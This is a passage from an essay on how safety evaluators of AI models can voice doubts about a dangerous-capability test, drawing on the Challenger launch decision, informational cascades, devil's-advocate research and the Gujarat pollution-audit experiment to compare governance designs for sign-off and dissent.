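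Refusing to sign is riskier for an auditor, because it can delay a launch and everyone will know who caused the delay. None of the three measures mentions refusing to sign a result the auditor doubts, so she should put her reasons in writing, where they might count as a protected disclosure.

A regulator can demand documents that she couldn't lawfully take, and can have an independent biologist read the 20 answers without publishing them. California's attorney general is an obvious choice for an OpenAI employee. His office, which is suing the company, began investigating the Hugging Face attack in September. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the complaint's claim that OpenAI had answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If the office is short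 of internal documents, it has good reason to listen to an insider. A confidential report may even harm her less than openly refusing to sign, unless so few people know about the 20 answers that the company can guess who sent it.

Resignation costs her a salary and possibly shares. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly 2 million dollars in vested equity when he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. If she resigns, the company also loses the one person who has read the wrong answers with this question in mind. If she leaves quietly, her test will still support the public summary, so on Davis's account she is still complicit. She would do better to report to the attorney general before she leaves, because SB 53 covers employees.

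Publication is the hardest option to justify, and she can't reverse it. She could face a lawsuit over confidential information, and the 20 answers contain details that are dangerous to publish. The European directive protects public disclosure mainly when an authority has failed to act in time or when there is an imminent danger or a risk of irreversible damage. The planned release of a model with downloadable weights might qualify if she had good evidence of the danger. Otherwise, she could publish only that the company had declined to check a documented doubt about a safety test. This might still breach her contract, but it would tell the public what she knows for certain without revealing the dangerous details or her unproven view of the model.

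## Why people stay silent, and which designs change that

The biology evaluator has stated her doubt at every stage so far, but many people in her position never do. Some assume that confident colleagues know something they don't, and others expect their managers to punish them. Even when people do object, their objections may not be passed on to whoever makes the decision, as happened the night before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986.

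### The Challenger teleconference

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the space shuttle Challenger accident, used testimony to reconstruct the night before the launch. Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets, had to tell NASA whether they were ready to fly. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each rocket. On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that it would be about 26 degrees Fahrenheit at launch the next morning. On the coldest earlier launch, the O-rings had been at 53 degrees, and hot gas had leaked past some of them. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, feared that colder, stiffer rubber would seal too slowly.

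That evening Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended on a conference call that NASA not launch below 53 degrees. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, supported him. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said that he was appalled by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that following it might mean waiting until April.

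NASA's managers had some grounds for their doubts. The second-worst leak had occurred on a launch at 75 degrees, and a motor tested on the ground at 36 degrees had not leaked. Boisjoly answered that the soot from the cold launch was blacker and had spread further. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he did not have the data to do so.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer privately, and Thiokol's staff stayed off the line for about thirty. Boisjoly and Thompson argued until they saw they were getting nowhere. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said the company had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then decided to recommend launching. They did not poll the engineers, and Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour.

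Lund later told the commission why he had changed his mind. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its rockets were ready, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody could prove that, and Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong even on the day of the accident, because five of them held. An evaluator who has to prove that a model would help a novice make a weapon is in much the same position, since only an attack would prove it.

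When the call resumed, Kilminster read out reasons for launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told Mulloy that he would not sign it, according to notes he wrote up afterwards (McDonald, 1986, in *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*). Kilminster signed instead, and his fax arrived at 11.27 p.m., so the refusal delayed the paperwork by less than half an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed* described McDonald as the person who usually signed, but Mulloy testified that Kilminster signed all such documents.

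McDonald kept arguing, telling Mulloy and Reinartz that he would cancel the launch because of the O-ring seals, the ice on the launch pad and a storm that was endangering the ships sent to recover the boosters. They replied that these were not his problems, but that they would pass the information on. Around midnight they telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and discussed the ships but did not mention the argument over the O-rings.

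Four senior officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The commission concluded that they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. A seal in one of the boosters failed, and all seven crew members died.

People on the calls had also heard the same words differently. After the first call that evening, one NASA manager thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, while Reinartz thought it was only raising questions. Just before the private discussion, McDonald remarked on the backup O-ring, meaning to raise a problem for Thiokol to evaluate, but Hardy took it as an argument for launching. Robert Ebeling, the Thiokol manager who had called the engineers together that afternoon, agreed with the objectors but did not confront management that night. According to the Online Ethics Center, he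 said ten years later that he should have done more. Reinartz could not have learned any of this from the silence that followed his question.

Challenger is much better evidence of how an objection can get lost in an organisation than of how often such objections are right, since the case is famous because the objectors were right.

### How a group can hide a doubt without anyone being afraid

According to Clearer Moves' *Structured Dissent*, an informational cascade begins when people defer to the first speakers because they assume those speakers know more. In a reputational cascade, people hide their doubts to protect their standing. Informational cascades can occur even among honest people who have nothing to fear.

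Suppose three evaluators judge in turn whether a model is above or below a danger threshold. They start out thinking the two equally likely, and each one's own evidence points the right way two times in three. The first says "below", which makes the odds 2 to 1 in favour of "below". The second also says "below", which raises the odds to 4 to 1. The third's evidence points to "above", which halves the odds to 2 to 1. "Below" is still her best guess, so she says "below" too. A fourth evaluator would learn nothing from her answer, because she would have said "below" whatever her evidence showed. He would therefore also say "below", even if his own evidence pointed to "above".

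If three evaluators who are each right two times in three write down their judgements before hearing each other, all three are right 8 times in 27 and exactly two are right 12 times in 27. The majority is therefore right 20 times in 27, or 74 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for one evaluator.

With only three people, speaking in turn gives the right majority verdict as often as judging independently, provided that anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced trusts her own. But the committee will overestimate the evidence when all three agree. Three independent judgements of "below" make the odds 8 to 1, so there is an 11 per cent chance that the model is over the threshold. Three given in turn make the odds only 4 to 1, a 20 per cent chance, because the third person follows the first two whatever her own evidence shows. If releasing a dangerous model is as bad as five needless delays,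 the committee should hold any model with more than a 17 per cent chance of being over the threshold. It would wrongly release this one if it treated the three judgements as independent.

Larger groups also lose accuracy when their members speak in turn. Nine evaluators reach the right majority verdict 79 per cent of the time this way, compared with 86 per cent when they write independently.

Real evaluators are rarely so independent. Three biologists who use the same faulty marking guide will tend to make the same mistake, even if they write their judgements separately. Real evaluators can also exchange reasons. If the third biologist shows the others 20 rejected answers that look right, they can read them and change their minds. Cascades are therefore most dangerous in meetings where people report a verdict without the evidence behind it.

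### What speaking up costs

McDonald's case shows how dissent can damage a career and how outsiders can limit the damage. Twelve days after the accident, according to KPBS (2021), he stood up at a closed hearing of the commission because a NASA official had glossed over Thiokol's opposition to the launch. Thiokol demoted him after he testified. The company put him in charge of redesigning the joints after members of Congress protested, but few dissenters can expect that kind of help.

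The best field evidence on retaliation is still the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's survey, in which three quarters of formal dissenters reported poor performance reviews. Aggrieved respondents may have inflated that figure, but it could also understate the risk, because the employees who most feared punishment probably never dissented. A better study would compare dissenters' reviews and promotions, before and after they objected, with those of similar colleagues who kept quiet.

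Even a modest risk can keep a conscientious person silent. Suppose an evaluator thinks her doubt has a 17 per cent chance of being right and that her managers will act on one objection in ten. If the two are unrelated, speaking up has less than a 2 per cent chance of preventing a mistake. If she also sees a one in four chance of losing a promotion, she is far more likely to harm her career than to prevent a mistake. An organisation can improve these odds by reducing the personal risk of speaking up or by making managers more likely to act on objections.

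### Genuine dissenters and devil's advocates

A company worried about silence might assign someone to disagree. Clearer Moves recommends this because colleagues expect the devil's advocate to object and won't hold it against her. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether an assigned objection works as well as a sincere one.

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case. She read arguments that seemed to come from other members of her group, but the experimenters had written them beforehand. Two of the others shared her preference for a low award. In some groups a third, person B, argued for a high one. Some participants learned that B really held this view, and others that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both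 cases. Each participant then listed her thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them and noted whether each was her own or a paraphrase of what she had read.

The assigned advocate seems mainly to have prompted people to find more support for what they already believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether it would help if the group knew the advocate's real opinion. In one version the advocate argued for a position she was known to hold, in another for one she was known to reject, and in a third nobody knew her view. A genuine dissenter did better than the advocate in all three versions, measured by the number and quality of the solutions people produced.

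Nemeth said in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* (Behavioral Scientist) that people can't really argue with someone who is only pretending to disagree. A sincere challenge, however, frees others to think for themselves, even when the challenger is wrong.

These tasks were short and low-stakes, so the results may not apply to specialists who spend weeks on a model. They still give a safety committee a reason to look for someone who actually doubts a result before appointing someone to argue against it. In the biology case, the committee should hear from the evaluator who read the 20 answers. A colleague assigned to argue her side would know less about them, and the other members could dismiss his objections as part of his assigned role.

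### Auditors whom the client doesn't choose

An outside evaluator who speaks honestly can also lose her next contract. The strongest evidence on how to change this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants that could cause heavy pollution had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and sent the results to the regulator. The plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area studied, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

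Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements, with the most accurate half receiving 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter receiving 35,000.

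Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, they placed 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the repeat measurements found only 19 per cent. The new system made a false report of compliance 23 percentage points less likely, a fall of about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

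The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Accurate reports changed behaviour where somebody was likely to act on them. Duflo and colleagues explained the pattern by noting that the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for extreme violations.

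The researchers tested the new rules as a package, so they could not tell how much each part contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised that change. They estimated the cost at about 1,300 dollars per plant and, very tentatively, the benefit at 7,300 dollars. They also warned that the gains might shrink over time if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

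**Assignment** could apply to AI evaluators with some changes. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but few organisations can test a leading AI model, and some of them have ties to particular developers. A government institute or an independent fund could choose among the qualified organisations and assign them for several years, because learning how a company works takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in financial auditing for the same reason.

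Paying evaluators from a **common pool** would solve less of the problem than it did in Gujarat, because access to a model can influence an evaluator in the same way as a fee. Some evaluators already refuse developers' money, as Transluce does with OpenAI, but they still need the developer's permission to see the model. Developers would therefore have to pay into the pool and agree to admit whichever evaluator it sent.

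**Repeat checks** are easier for AI tests than for smoke, because the answers stay on file. A second team that re-marked a random fifth of the 300 biology answers would on average see four of the 20 disputed ones. The engineers in Gujarat, however, used the same methods as the auditors, so they could catch carelessness and fabrication but not a faulty method. Biologists who applied the same marking guide would likewise reject the same repairs, so at least some of them should mark without it.

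**Paying for accuracy** transfers worst to AI evaluation. An evaluator's count of right answers can be checked against a second count, but nobody can measure whether a model has crossed a threshold defined in words. If a fund paid evaluators to agree with a second team, it would reward them for guessing that team's answers. It could reasonably pay for accuracy on planted cases with known answers.

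Most AI evaluators probably aren't fabricating results, so copying these rules is unlikely to bring an 80 per cent improvement. The experiment is most relevant to a narrower worry, that evaluators who depend on a developer will settle borderline questions in the developer's favour.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | How it helps | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer appoints and pays | An evaluator can't lose work by displeasing the client | Strong for pollution audits, but only as part of a package | The developer still controls access |
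| Judgements written before discussion | Early speakers can't sway the others | Mostly theoretical | Doesn't correct errors that everyone shares |
| Anonymity | Managers have nobody to punish | Mostly argument | Colleagues can often guess, and nobody can question the objector |
| Duty to reply | An objection is more likely to count | Case studies, and dissenters' own requests for a formal answer | A manager can reply without reconsidering |
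| Protected career paths | Speaking costs less | Weak, since fear persisted at the nuclear regulator despite rules against retaliation | It is hard to show why someone missed a promotion |

Written judgements are the best place to start because they take very little effort. If each of the roughly ten engineers in Utah had written "launch" or "don't launch" before the managers conferred, Kilminster would have had to send NASA a recommendation that his own staff's notes contradicted, or deliberately leave the notes out. An AI company could have each evaluator record a verdict, a probability and the main reason before each safety committee meeting, and keep these first versions on file even if people later changed their minds.

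Requiring everyone to submit a note also makes anonymity more useful. The chair can read all the notes out without names, whereas colleagues can often work out who wrote a note if only the worried employee submits one. Before the Meeting argues that an anonymous doubt should work better than a devil's advocate's because the group knows that somebody really holds it, which it calls *conviction by proxy*. The argument is plausible, but it extends Nemeth's findings to a case she didn't test in these experiments.

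The duty to reply should include a duty to pass the objection on. Mulloy and Reinartz answered McDonald, but their answer was useless because they did not pass his objection higher. NASA's rules now address this failure by requiring that a formal dissent go to the next level of management and that the level above that be notified. A safety committee could similarly attach every unresolved objection, in the objector's own words, to its recommendation. The chief executive could still overrule the objection, but could not later claim not to have known about it.

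Companies rely most on promises not to retaliate, which are the least convincing form of protection. These promises would be more credible if someone outside the dissenter's line of management wrote her next two performance reviews, and if the board received a yearly comparison of dissenters' pay and promotions with those of their colleagues. At a small company the comparison would cover too few people to prove much, but managers would know that the board was checking.

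### Delay, deadlock and strategic objections

Managers have reason to fear that easy dissent will slow work down. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectic inquiry, in which members debate two plans built on opposing assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish than the dialectic inquiry groups. The study compared two kinds of organised disagreement, so it doesn't show how much time either adds to an ordinary meeting.

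Mulloy's complaint about the timing of Thiokol's objection is worth taking seriously, because a new safety limit the night before a launch is disruptive even when it is correct. But Boisjoly had already warned in a memo that without a dedicated team to fix the joint, NASA risked losing a flight and its launch pad. NASA had also formally restricted launches because of the O-rings, and Mulloy had waived the restriction for six flights in a row without senior officials learning of it. An organisation that deals with objections early will face fewer of them just before a launch.

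Deadlock is a danger mainly when an objection works as a veto. If three evaluators are each right two times in three, and any one of them can block a release, they would clear a safe model only 8 times in 27, compared with 20 under majority voting. They would clear a dangerous model once in 27 times instead of 7. If 10 of every 200 models are dangerous, the veto needlessly delays about 84 more safe models and stops about two more dangerous ones. The veto is worth having only if missing a dangerous model is at least as bad as 38 needless delays.

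A dissent could delay a release for three working days without being a veto. During that time, the sign-off officer would have to answer it in writing or order a check. All objections to the same release would share the same three days, so nobody could prolong the delay by continuing to object. This would meet the concern behind OpenAI's rule that its advisory group can't "filibuster". The officer could extend the delay if needed, but would have to give a reason.

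Some people will object for bad reasons, perhaps to hold up a rival team or to build a case against a manager. The committee should ask every objector to name a result that would change her mind, rather than try to judge her motives, since an accusation of bad faith is also the easiest way to dismiss an honest objector. Someone who only wants to cause delay will find it hard to name such a result, and if she does, the committee can run the check. If the company records how often these checks support the objectors, it should keep those records out of performance reviews.

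The same conditions should apply to someone who thinks a model has been wrongly held back. A product manager who believes a test flagged a harmless model would have to name the fault and the check that would settle it, and the sign-off officer would have to answer in writing within the same three days.
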